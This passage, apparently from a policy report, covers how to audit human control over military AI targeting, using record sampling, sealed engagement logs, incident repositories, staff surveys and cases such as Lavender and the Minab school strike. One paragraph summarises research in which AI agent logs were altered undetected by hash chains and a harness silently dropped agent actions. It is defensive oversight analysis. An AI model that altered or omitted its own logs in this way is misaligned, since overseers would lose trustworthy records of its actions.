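| Attack drones | 120 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 24 |
| All | 12,000 | 300 | 20 | 1.4% | 168 |

Dividing 20 failures by 300 records gives a failure rate of 6.7%, which is far too high for the force as a whole because the assessor deliberately sampled so many drone engagements. Weighting each type by its real number of engagements gives 1.4%. But a ministry that published only the 1.4% would conceal that a fifth of the sampled drone engagements failed. Sampling each type separately also left only 150 software records, which put the software's failure rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 4.7%. The software is the most heavily used system, and an assessor who wanted a firmer figure for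 it would have to read more of its records.

### Missing records as a finding

Suppose that 30 of the 300 engagements have no usable record and the other 270 show no failures. A ministry that dropped the 30 could report no failures, with an upper bound of 1.1% on the failure rate. But if all 30 were failures, the rate in the sample would be 10%. Statistics alone can't narrow that gap, because the missing engagements may differ from the rest. The assessor should publish both figures and add that nobody can check about 1,200 of the year's engagements, a tenth of the total.

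Zhao offers a rule for judging claims that every action met a policy. One genuine exception contradicts such a claim, even if other records are missing. The claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records cover every action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and auditors have to name the missing record. This rule is better than counting missing records as passes, which would make deleting a record the easiest way to improve a unit's results, or as failures, which would make units that fight under heavy jamming look careless.

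Under this rule, the 270 clean records would not be enough to decide the claim "an officer checked every target against a second source". Even 300 clean records would not prove that officers checked every target, so an assessor who works from a sample should test a claim about a rate instead. The report should also explain why records were lost. If jamming destroyed 25 of the missing records and a server overwrote the other five after a month, the force can fix the server in an afternoon.

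### Sealing records before anyone asks for them

A unit that expects an assessor might alter its records first. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a defence against this. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, and had in mind a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remote-controlled ones.

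Inspecting the weapons beforehand would achieve little, because the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and a force could load different software once the inspectors had left. Nuclear inspectors had better tools. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, and notes that AI has no comparable method. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed to check attacks afterwards:

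1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video view of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander hold physical keys containing their identity codes, and the weapon doesn't work without the keys.
2. The force marks the stretch of data from just before the target was selected until the command to attack. It keeps this record itself.
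3. A computer calculates a hash of the record, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the record produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
4. A "glass box" on the console, whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the command.
5. Another glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its code over the link to this box. The command must have come before the shot, and the presence of the console's code shows that the two were in contact.
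6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes on regular visits and check that the boxes work.
7. Later, the organisation asks for the full record of a particular attack and calculates the hash again. If the new code matches the old one, nobody has altered the record in between.

Gubrud's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) suggested opening a random quota of records as well as those of suspicious attacks. In Altmann's 2024 version, suspicion might arise from, for example, a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm split into more groups than the force could have had operators for. He would keep records closed for months, though probably not much more than a year, so that they would no longer help the enemy when opened.

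This timetable suits an annual assessment. An assessor could collect codes throughout 2027, draw 300 at random in 2028 and then ask for the matching records. Units would have committed to all their records before learning which ones the assessor would read.

A country could do this without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes as a confidence-building measure, and a national auditor could presumably do the same. A force could also publish the codes, but each comes with a time stamp, so the full list would reveal how often the force attacked and when, although Gubrud and Altmann expected a leaked database to contain only gibberish. To avoid this, the force could publish one combined hash a week and give the individual codes only to the assessor. It should also add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the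 contents of a short record and test the guess against the code.

### True records and considered decisions

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since someone sealed it, but not that the record was true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with AI agents that write software. They made the program that runs one agent omit the agent's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry before it, passed its check in all 28 runs.

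Careful reading did not reliably detect alterations either. In a separate test, the researchers altered one place in each of 115 records and showed the altered and original versions to human readers. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

A separately written log worked much better. The researchers' own system recorded the traffic between the program and the AI model, and comparing this record with the program's log caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison also exposed gaps that nobody had deliberately introduced. One widely used program had left out some of the agent's attempted actions in 19 of 28 runs, even though its logs looked perfectly orderly.

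The glass box on the weapon is a separate writer of this kind, at least for the fact and time of firing. If it detects a shot that the console did not record, the assessor knows that a record is missing. Armed forces already have other records that could serve the same purpose. Suppose a ship loads 50 interceptors, returns with 8 and has engagement records that account for 39. Records for three interceptors are missing. The supply office that counts the interceptors belongs to the same navy, but the crew would need its help to hide the discrepancy. For targeting software, the separate writer could be a network server, run by a different command, that every approval must pass through.

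Other recent proposals come mainly from work on civilian AI agents. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) would store hashes outside the operator's control, for example on a blockchain or with a time-stamping service. This would make later changes to the log easier to detect, but it could not recover events the operator never logged. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) does address the military. For chosen classes of engagement, it would technically prevent a weapon from using force until each designated officer's separate system had approved it. The paper leaves the application to lethal autonomous weapons for later work. Gubrud and Altmann's design is still at an early stage. In 2024 Altmann wrote that it needed development, testing and a systematic study of how a state might cheat.

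None of these methods can establish whether an officer thought about a decision. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and an officer could lend someone a key. According to Zhao, even complete records cannot show what an approver understood. An officer who approved every recommendation without reading it would leave flawless sealed records, so the assessor still has to check whether officers rejected recommendations that were wrong.

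The 2013 scheme also relies on the standard that a person selects each target. A radar-hunting drone on a two-hour search receives no command at the moment of attack, so the console has no command to seal. If national policy permits such a weapon, the force could seal the launch order and its limits before take-off. The assessor could then compare them with the drone's flight path, if the data survived.

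### Incident and near-miss reports

Random samples often miss rare events. If five of the 12,000 engagements nearly hit a hospital, a sample of 300 has about an 88% chance of missing all five (0.975⁵ ≈ 0.88). To find these cases, the assessor depends on people reporting that something went wrong.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Kelly's bill, one of the draft's sources, would require the Pentagon to keep such a repository, with reports of malfunctions that affect the use of force and human-machine failures that affect an operator's control. It would also include cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. If an officer stopped a recommended strike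 on a school, such a report would be evidence that the software failed and that the officer had real control.

Schiff's bill would put the Pentagon's director of operational testing in charge of the repository and doesn't mention near misses. It exempts systems that only identify potential targets from the duty to keep engagement records, but apparently not from the repository. Investigators might therefore receive a report about such a system and have no log to check it against. A House subcommittee proposed a broader programme that, as MeriTalk describes it, would track AI problems across the whole department, from development to operation. Its count of problems could include faults in software unrelated to the use of force.

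Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to follow the model of aviation safety reporting where practicable. In the best-known American system, pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. The bill would protect operators who raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls. But reporting incidents would be compulsory, and the Pentagon, which employs the operators, would run the repository. An operator who reports an unintended strike may also be providing evidence of a crime, which is rarely true of a pilot who reports a wrong turn on a taxiway.

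Reports of near misses can increase even when near misses become less common. Suppose a force has 400 near misses in one year and operators report 10% of them, which makes 40 reports. The next year, better training cuts near misses to 300, but operators have come to trust the reporting system and report 30% of them, which makes 90 reports. If a commander discouraged reporting, reports could fall while near misses rose.

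The random sample gives the assessor an estimate of failures that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The six failures out of 300 suggested about 240 failures in the year. If the repository contains 60 reports of the same kind of failure, units reported roughly a quarter of the failures. Given the range of 110 to 515 failures, the true share is probably between 12% and 55%. That is imprecise, but it is enough to reject a claim that units report nearly everything. The assessor could publish this share each year beside the number of reports. Kelly's bill would not require either figure to be public. It provides for a classified briefing to the defence committees at least every six months.

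## Evidence from staff surveys and outside investigations

Engagement records can show that a unit stopped checking targets against a second source in June, but they rarely show why. The unit may have had a new commander, a quota, or a software update that moved the second source to another menu. An assessor can find out by asking the staff. Journalists and human rights researchers also question staff, usually without the ministry's help, and much of what citizens know about military AI comes from them.

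### One project from each of ten organisations

In October 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, published a rare survey of people who build military AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy so that they can be adopted faster. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Pentagon officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher.

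The survey compared the projects with the six tenets in the Pentagon's 2021 memo, which cover governance, users' trust, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation and the workforce. The table gives the main answers, each with a question an assessor could ask next. Most of the answers come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten | Follow-up question |
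|---|---|---|
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said there were none | Do the contract or test plan cover the same points? |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know | Who will do it, and can they suspend the system? |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not | How did each office look for risks? |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to | What has each body changed or stopped? |
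| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps | When did the last one take place? |

News reports differ on the first answer. KJZZ reports that four officials said their requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, which could mean that the requirements conflicted with them. EconoTimes' wording suggests that the requirements omitted the tenets. That would be less serious, because a project can test its software and train its users without mentioning the tenets in its requirements.

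The six offices that identified risks in their answers may have been more careful than the four that found none, because any system for finding targets has some risk in combat.

Some officials also described obstacles an assessor would probably face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force respondent said that the data, algorithms and other characteristics of companies' proprietary models were not transparent.

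GAO also found that the Responsible AI Division, one of the offices that are supposed to help, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorised the posts, including one for an AI ethicist. That is one person for every 126 reported projects, although the division doesn't run the projects and the services do most of the work of applying the tenets. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

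A working council that coordinates the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, officials from four parts of the department had problems that more collaboration could have eased, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

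In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished. This count gives every task the same weight, but appointing Responsible AI leads, one of the first tasks officials completed, is probably much easier than building a good test for targeting software.

### How far ten answers can go

GAO warns against applying the survey results to the whole department. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten projects at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 17% to 69%, or about 64 to 260 of 378 projects. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample wasn't random. Each organisation supplied one answer, whether it had five projects or 100, and if the organisations helped choose the projects, they had reason to offer ones that would make them look good.

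The officials were also describing their own projects, which gave them more reason to exaggerate their safeguards than their failures. The four admissions about requirements are therefore better evidence than the seven assurances about monitoring. An assessor could check an assurance by asking for the monitoring plan and the name of the person who will carry it out. The answers from the three who did not know about monitoring are harder to interpret, because there may have been no plan, or a colleague may have written one that the respondent had never seen.

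Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that some projects were at an early stage. A team still choosing its training data may reasonably not know how the armed forces will monitor the finished product, but it would be alarming if a team didn't know this about software already in use. An annual survey should therefore report answers by project stage and ask early-stage teams again before their software enters use.

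The answers were also old by the time they were published. Officials completed the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, during or just after the council's long break, and the results came out 14 months later. In the meantime, the Pentagon had called for an "AI-first" force and faster development in a new strategy, and the United States had gone to war with Iran. GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, but a yearly assessment would need a much quicker survey.

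Even a complete and honest survey on the tenets would not test human control, because the tenets mainly concern how the department organises its work on AI. A project could have an active oversight board, trained staff and continuous monitoring while its users approved every target without reading the details. A small team that had never heard of the tenets might give its operators plenty of time to decide and a reliable abort command. The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020 address human control more directly, because they call for people to exercise appropriate judgment and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

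The tenets can still support control indirectly. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that human control requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, gained through development, testing and training. A later survey could address control more directly, for example by asking users how many minutes they have for each recommendation and when they last rejected one.

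### Interviews with practitioners

Fixed questions mostly reveal problems that the survey's designers expected. The AutoPractices project at the University of Southern Denmark used open questions. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) describes how researchers recruited current and former military personnel, lawyers, engineers, academics, campaigners and people from industry. Participants could answer an online questionnaire or give an interview, and the team held two workshops in May and June 2025 to discuss a draft. Forty-nine people contributed to the final version, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (AutoPractices Project, 2026), which recommends practices from the first plans for a system to its retirement.

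Most of the participants' answers concerned the early stages of a system's life. The toolkit warns that commanders may believe they have more influence than they do, because other people's earlier decisions have narrowed their choices. For example, a designer may decide that a targeting screen will show a building's score but not the date of the photograph it is based on. The officer can still reject the target but cannot tell that the photograph is four years old. An assessor who interviewed only officers might hear that they were in full control, so designers belong on the interview list too.

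Some of the suggestions would leave evidence. One participant proposed contracts that let the armed forces demand changes at no extra cost if a system's behaviour drifts and reduces meaningful human control. An assessor can check contracts for such a clause. The toolkit also recommends having several operators review a targeting decision and, after a malfunction, recording the views of the people involved as well as the technical data. Other recommendations, such as a culture of honest feedback, are sensible but much harder to check.

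Like the GAO survey, the project can't show how common anything is. The researchers chose people for their expertise, participation was voluntary, and everyone spoke in a personal capacity. The team also decided not to publish how many participants came from each professional group. Above all, participants were recommending good practice, so if 30 of the 49 had recommended a second source of intelligence, that would not mean 61% of targeting officers use one. An assessor could adapt the method by interviewing the users of one system about their last shift, because "How many targets did you reject on Tuesday?" is harder to answer with official policy than "Do you check targets?"

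### What operators might say in confidence

One AutoPractices participant wanted people to be able to report mistakes "without restraint". Another warned against letting record-keeping become extensive surveillance of staff. Confidential reports to an assessor could satisfy both. Operators could describe things that no log contains, such as a commander who mocked people for rejecting targets, a login that three officers shared, or a warning that appeared so often that everyone ignored it.

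A few reports don't reveal how widespread a problem is, and operators may lie in an ordinary survey if the truth could end their careers. Randomised response is a survey method that protects them. Suppose an assessor asks 400 operators whether they approved any target last month without opening a second source. Each operator secretly tosses a coin. After heads, they answer truthfully, and after tails, they answer yes whatever the truth is. A yes therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it. If 248 operators, or 62%, say yes, the assessor can still estimate the share who skipped the check:

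**share who skipped the check = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24**

The added privacy makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin is about 9.5 percentage points either way, compared with 4.2 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. But if half of the guilty operators lied in the direct survey, its estimate would be 12%, which is precise but wrong. Randomised response works only if operators trust it enough to say yes after tails, and it is little use in a unit of 12 people.

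### Lavender and the other Israeli tools

Journalists can reach some people who will not talk to officials. The six intelligence officers behind the +972 report on Lavender spoke anonymously about their own work. Besides describing the 20-second reviews discussed earlier, they said the software had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said a check of several hundred names had found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 600 shifts at eight minutes a name.

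The 20-second figure is a recollection, not a measurement. Agreement between several sources makes invention less likely, but readers can't tell how many units the six officers came from or whether their experience was typical. As noted earlier, Kahn and colleagues doubt such reports.

Whether 20 seconds was enough depends on the work done beforehand. A short final confirmation might be reasonable if analysts had already spent hours on a person's file, but it was barely a review if the software's score was most of the case against that person. The officers described something close to the second situation and said that nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence behind a recommendation. In its denial, the Israeli military described the first. It has an interest in that account and has not published review times that would support it. The military did confirm that a tool exists and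 that analysts use it, so the dispute is about how they use it.

Human Rights Watch has investigated Lavender and three other Israeli digital tools. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, Where's Daddy? signals when a listed person has reached a particular place, and the third uses mobile phone data to monitor whether residents have left an area. The organisation concludes in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that all four tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increases the risk to civilians.

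Outsiders can reach such a conclusion without seeing a strike file. For the phone tool, they need to know only how it works and how bad the power cuts are. Suppose 1,000 people with phones live in a district and 600 leave. If half of those who stay can't charge their phones, a tool that counts active phones will detect 200 people instead of 400.

But a tool's weakness does not show how an officer used it. The officer may have ignored the phone count, or checked it against drone video. Human Rights Watch reflects this uncertainty by describing conditions in which Israeli forces "may violate" the law, rather than attributing a particular unlawful strike to the software. The organisation also co-founded Stop Killer Robots and wants a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions, but readers can test the argument about phones for themselves.

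### A Russian drone in Ukraine

Wreckage gives investigators evidence that doesn't depend on witnesses. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone then in use in the Sumy region of north-eastern Ukraine. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Inside, the agency had found a small Nvidia computer suitable for running image-recognition software.

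The hardware makes the claim plausible, and independent engineers can assess published photographs of the parts. But it does not establish how much control Russian operators had in any given attack. The crew could have used the same computer either to keep the camera on a vehicle they had chosen before launch or to attack the first vehicle the software recognised. Investigators would need the software and mission settings, or a flight log, to tell which happened. Ukrainian intelligence also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, so an assessor should look for a second examination of the wreckage.

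The same gap affects lists of autonomous weapons, which describe what a weapon can do but can't show which mode an operator selected on a particular day. Human Rights Watch, for example, names Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Zala Lancet as weapons that integrate AI in critical functions.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-led air campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Most reported death tolls are between about 150 and 180, and many of the dead were children. In March The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible, and that the military had relied on outdated target data. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian naval base.

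In the same campaign, US forces reportedly used Maven to help choose munitions as well as targets. Human Rights Watch notes that senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's speed and scale, and that some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. But as of early December, no public evidence appears to show that AI selected the school or that an officer approved the strike because of a software recommendation.

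At least three explanations fit the public evidence. Maven might have recommended the building from old data. Officers might have taken it from an existing target list and used the software only to set priorities or match a weapon to it. Or AI might have had no part in this strike. The damage would look the same in each case, so satellite images and missile fragments can't show which explanation is correct.

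AI could also have contributed indirectly, by helping produce so many targets that officers had no time to recheck old ones, even if the software did not recommend the school as a target. To test this explanation, an assessor would need to know when someone last checked the building, how many targets that person handled, and whether a recent image was available. The engagement record should include the dated intelligence and the officer's workload, but outsiders rarely see it. Human Rights Watch argues that if a force shortens its own decision time by choosing an AI-enabled method, it can't use the resulting time pressure to excuse missed precautions.

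If the newspaper's account is right, people attacked a building based on information that was years out of date. Under the indicators above, that is a failure of human control even if AI played no part. An assessment that covered only attacks with a proven AI role might leave out Minab until someone released the records.

### Outcomes, patterns and missing totals

Outsiders can often establish what a strike hit, roughly how many people died, and which systems a force had in service. They can also use officials' claims about speed. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype. After a 2025 trial in Estonia, officials said it cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes. Such a claim gives an assessor reason to ask which checks can be done in that time.

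Outsiders can sometimes estimate the maximum average time that officers could have spent reviewing each target. Suppose a ministry announces 1,000 new targets in 24 hours, and a leak reveals that 60 officers approved them, each working one eight-hour shift. The officers had 480 working hours in total, or about 29 minutes per target if they did nothing else. They might still have spent two hours on one target and ten seconds on another. The estimate also requires the number of officers, which is rarely public.

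It is even harder to tell from documented cases whether AI makes attacks more dangerous. Suppose investigators identify 40 strikes that wrongly hit civilians in a war with 20,000 strikes, and AI helped select the target in ten of the 40. If the force used AI in 8,000 strikes, the documented error rate is about 0.13% with AI and 0.25% without it. If it used AI in only 2,000, the rates are 0.5% and 0.17%. The same cases can support opposite conclusions depending on how many strikes used AI, which only the force knows. Investigators also find errors more easily in a city with working phones and surviving witnesses than in a remote valley.

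An official assessor could combine the outsiders' list with the force's internal incident reports. Suppose outsiders document 40 wrongful strikes, the force's own staff report 60, and 12 appear on both lists. The outsiders have then found 12 of the 60 internal cases, or 20%. If they found the same share of all wrongful strikes, the total would be:

**estimated total = 40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200**

The two lists contain 88 different strikes, so about 112 would be missing from both. This method assumes that a strike's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. But a strike that kills many people in a city is likely to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A force might also open a file only after reading about a strike in a newspaper, so the assessor should count only internal reports that staff filed before the story appeared.

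## The record of existing public reports on weapons and secret activities

Governments and campaigners already publish regular reports on weapons programmes, air strikes, secret surveillance and landmines. None of them measures human control over AI, but their history shows how long such reports last and whether the people they assess behave differently afterwards. The auditors and judges who produce some of these reports have worked for years with material comparably sensitive to military AI. This gives some reason to doubt the argument in *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) that military AI will probably stay too highly classified for outsiders to audit.

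### Weapons programmes by name

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) is the 24th in a series that federal law requires. The July edition covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes: 75 major ones, 23 on a fast-track route and six future ones. GAO chooses them by cost and stage, sends the programme offices a questionnaire, collects their documents and interviews officials. It then publishes a page or two on individual programmes, including the Orca, a large uncrewed submarine, and the Sentinel, a nuclear missile.

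An assessor outside the Pentagon can therefore publish judgments on named, sensitive weapons, which is more than one would expect from Marijan's argument. But GAO mainly examines cost, schedule and technology, which are easier to discuss in public than how long an operator has to stop an attack.

This year the average time to deliver a first capability rose to more than 12 years. Of the 40 programmes that entered the fast-track route between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. GAO recommended that such programmes either begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

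GAO also found that several programmes had postponed interim milestones without changing their delivery dates. If a programme moves an important test from 2026 to 2027 but still promises delivery in 2029, an auditor who sees only the current plan may find it reasonable. Comparing it with last year's edition would show that the team has lost a year without admitting it. An assessor of human control could use the same comparison to identify a ministry that promised better engagement records "by 2029" every year while repeatedly postponing the work needed to produce them.

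The series has lasted, but its effect on the Pentagon seems modest. GAO reports that programme results have not improved and that the department has not yet fully carried out many of the recommendations it has accepted since 2022. Nobody knows how slow the programmes would have been without the reports.

### Counting civilian deaths

In July 2016 President Obama signed Executive Order 13732, which required the government to publish a yearly count of US strikes outside areas of active hostilities and of the people they killed. The first release, covering 2009 to 2015, listed 473 strikes and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, had counted between 380 and 801 civilian deaths, so its lowest figure was more than three times the highest official one.

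The government published one more count, for 2016. The Trump administration then missed its first deadline, in 2018, which Human Rights First called "an affront to the rule of law". In March 2019 President Trump revoked the reporting duty and left the rest of the order in force. Congress imposed a similar duty that December and added a requirement to explain any gap between official and outside estimates. But the new duty ran only until 2022, according to the *Reference Guide* from CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

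A broader report, on civilian casualties from US military operations, has survived. Section 1057 of the fiscal 2018 defence act requires the Pentagon to send it to Congress by 1 May each year and publish it at the same time, unless the defence secretary certifies that publication would threaten national security. Congress has since added requirements, such as details of each incident and separate figures for men, women and children.

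Section 1057 has come close to expiring. The text reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations*, which covers 2018, ended the reporting duty after five years. By the time of the department's *CY2022 Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in U.S. Military Operations*, the limit was seven years, which would have ended the duty in December 2024. The Pentagon has submitted two reports since then, so Congress has presumably extended it again.

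The official totals of civilian deaths vary widely from year to year. The Pentagon acknowledged 132 deaths for 2019, according to CIVIC (2020), and 12 for 2021, according to Garlasco's *The US Undercounts Civilian Deaths Again*. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) gives two deaths for 2024. The latest edition, from the Department of War (2026), gives 153 deaths and 243 injuries for 2025, all from three air strikes in Yemen in April. Congress received it on 11 August, more than three months late.

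### How a method can lower the count

The Yemen Data Project, which tracks air strikes in Yemen, recorded at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured in the same campaign, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The official figures are about 64% of that total for deaths and 52% for injuries. The Pentagon attributes such gaps to differences in information and method, and outside groups make mistakes, but several of the Pentagon's rules also tend to lower its count.

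The total excludes cases that are still being assessed. When the Pentagon closed its figures on 1 February 2026, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had found civilian harm in three Yemen incidents and was still assessing another 15. Those 15 and three open cases in Somalia make up the 18 mentioned in Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). A reader who sees only "153 killed" will not know that most of the Yemen cases are undecided.

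The reports sometimes give no outcome for cases that were open in an earlier edition. According to the report on 2024, Central Command was assessing eight allegations by non-governmental groups about strikes in Yemen that year. The report on 2025 gives no outcome for them. Casualties can also take years to appear in the reports. The latest edition adds eight deaths and 14 injuries from a January 2018 raid in Iraq, eight and a half years after it happened.

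The standard of proof also affects the official count. The Pentagon counts an incident only if it concludes that US operations "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. Suppose each of ten strikes has a 40% chance of having killed five civilians. The expected number of deaths is 20 (10 × 0.40 × 5), but the official count is zero because no strike meets the standard. If the chance were 60%, the expected number would be 30 and the official count 50. The rule can therefore produce a count that is too low or too high. It is probably too low where investigators have little evidence from the ground. In the three Yemen cases that the Pentagon confirmed, the units involved neither interviewed witnesses nor visited the sites, because the area was contested.

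The largest disagreement is about who counts as a civilian. The Intercept reports that US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people in 2025. The official number of civilian casualties is zero. The administration describes the dead as "narcoterrorists", but The Intercept reports that the administration has offered no evidence for this, and that a senior officer told a classified briefing that some victims of the first attack may have been trafficked. More investigators would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how to classify the dead rather than how many there were. A ministry could similarly report no problems with human control over military AI by deciding that its targeting software is not AI.

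A military that reports on the civilian harm it causes can also make its published total look better by cutting its investigative staff, because fewer investigators complete fewer cases. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had made progress on a plan to reduce and investigate civilian harm, with new policies, dedicated staff and a shared database in development. Officials then proposed large cuts. The secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but the army had stopped funding the database, many of the staff had left or moved to other work, and the steering committee had not met since December 2024. An official told The Intercept that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

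The Pentagon seems to have put little care into the latest edition of its civilian casualty report. The table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured in a strike near Saada, while the paragraph below it gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The table is probably right, since an official also told The Intercept that 68 people died. If the paragraph were right, the year's total would be 132 deaths instead of 153. The stated cost of preparing the report is $2,450, compared with about $19,000 in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties In Connection With United States Military Operations* (2021). But the cost statement appears to have been copied from the previous edition, because only the fiscal years differ, while the amounts, date and reference number are the same. The Yemen entries also lack the separate figures for men, women and children.

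Both recent editions state, with only the year changed, that all operations were consistent with the order's best practices. Neither explains how the Pentagon checked this. In May 2026, however, the inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its civilian harm policy, which federal law requires.

The reports have still had some practical value. After civil society groups provided information, investigators re-examined a 2018 air strike in Somalia and acknowledged a teenager's death, in addition to two deaths they had already accepted. After an accident at a US weapons range in Syria killed one child and injured two others, the assessment recommended a fence. Larger changes seem to have come from other sources. The inspector general cites a GAO finding that nine studies, by RAND and military and oversight bodies, were fundamental to the 2022 plan on civilian harm.

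The next edition should cover the war with Iran, including the school in Minab. Central Command's chief told senators in May that 13,629 munitions had led to one active civilian casualty investigation. None of the section 1057 requirements that CIVIC lists concerns software, so even a complete entry on Minab could omit whether AI helped choose the target.

The Pentagon could have reported the deaths in Yemen more honestly, with little more evidence, by printing "153 deaths in three completed cases; 15 cases undecided; outside estimate of at least 238 deaths". An assessor of human control should present unresolved engagements in the same way.

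### Error rates for secret surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and compel American companies to help. The agencies inevitably collect some Americans' messages too, and rules limit when officials may search for them. Every six months, the Department of Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) assess compliance by the National Security Agency, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, and publish the results with redactions.

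These assessments are the closest existing model for a public compliance assessment of classified operations. They compare conduct with written rules, give error rates, and describe what went wrong. Marijan's doubts still partly apply, because executive branch employees write them.

The headline rate is a poor guide to how well the agencies behave. According to ODNI, it is the number of all compliance incidents divided by the average number of "tasked facilities", such as the email addresses and phone numbers under surveillance. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and 200,000 tasked facilities, a rate of 0.5%. If extra improper searches raise the number of incidents to 1,600 in the next period, while the agencies double the number of facilities to 400,000, the rate falls to 0.4% even though incidents have risen by 60%. ODNI calls the rate an "imperfect proxy" and publishes other measures beside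 it.

A compliance rate for searches alone is more useful. An internal FBI audit found that 96% of searches complied with the rules after reforms in 2021 and 2022, up from 82% before, according to HSToday. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that a later Justice Department review found 98.6% compliance for searches about Americans. Different reviewers did the two checks, so the rates may not be strictly comparable. The department's inspector general nevertheless concluded that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, and that most remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes.

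The number of searches of Americans' data also fell, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record's *FBI searched Section 702 database half as much in 2023*. If the later compliance rate of 98.6% had applied in 2023, about 800 searches would still have broken the rules. Readers need both the rate and the total to calculate this number.

The written verdicts are less informative. For the year to May 2022, ODNI and the Justice Department found that the agencies' work "generally reflects a focused and concerted effort" to comply, and ODNI used the same words for the following six months. That wording could describe an agency with a compliance rate of 82% or one with 98.6%. A military assessor should set the pass mark before seeing the evidence, so that the verdict depends on the results.

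Publication is also slow. ODNI (2023) released the assessments for June 2020 to May 2021 about 28 months after the period ended. ODNI (2025) released the 29th assessment, covering June to November 2022, in July 2025, so the delay had grown to more than 31 months. By then Congress had debated the surveillance power and passed new reforms in April 2024, so voters could not have used the assessment to judge that debate. For targeting software that changes every month, a report this late would mostly describe versions no longer in use.

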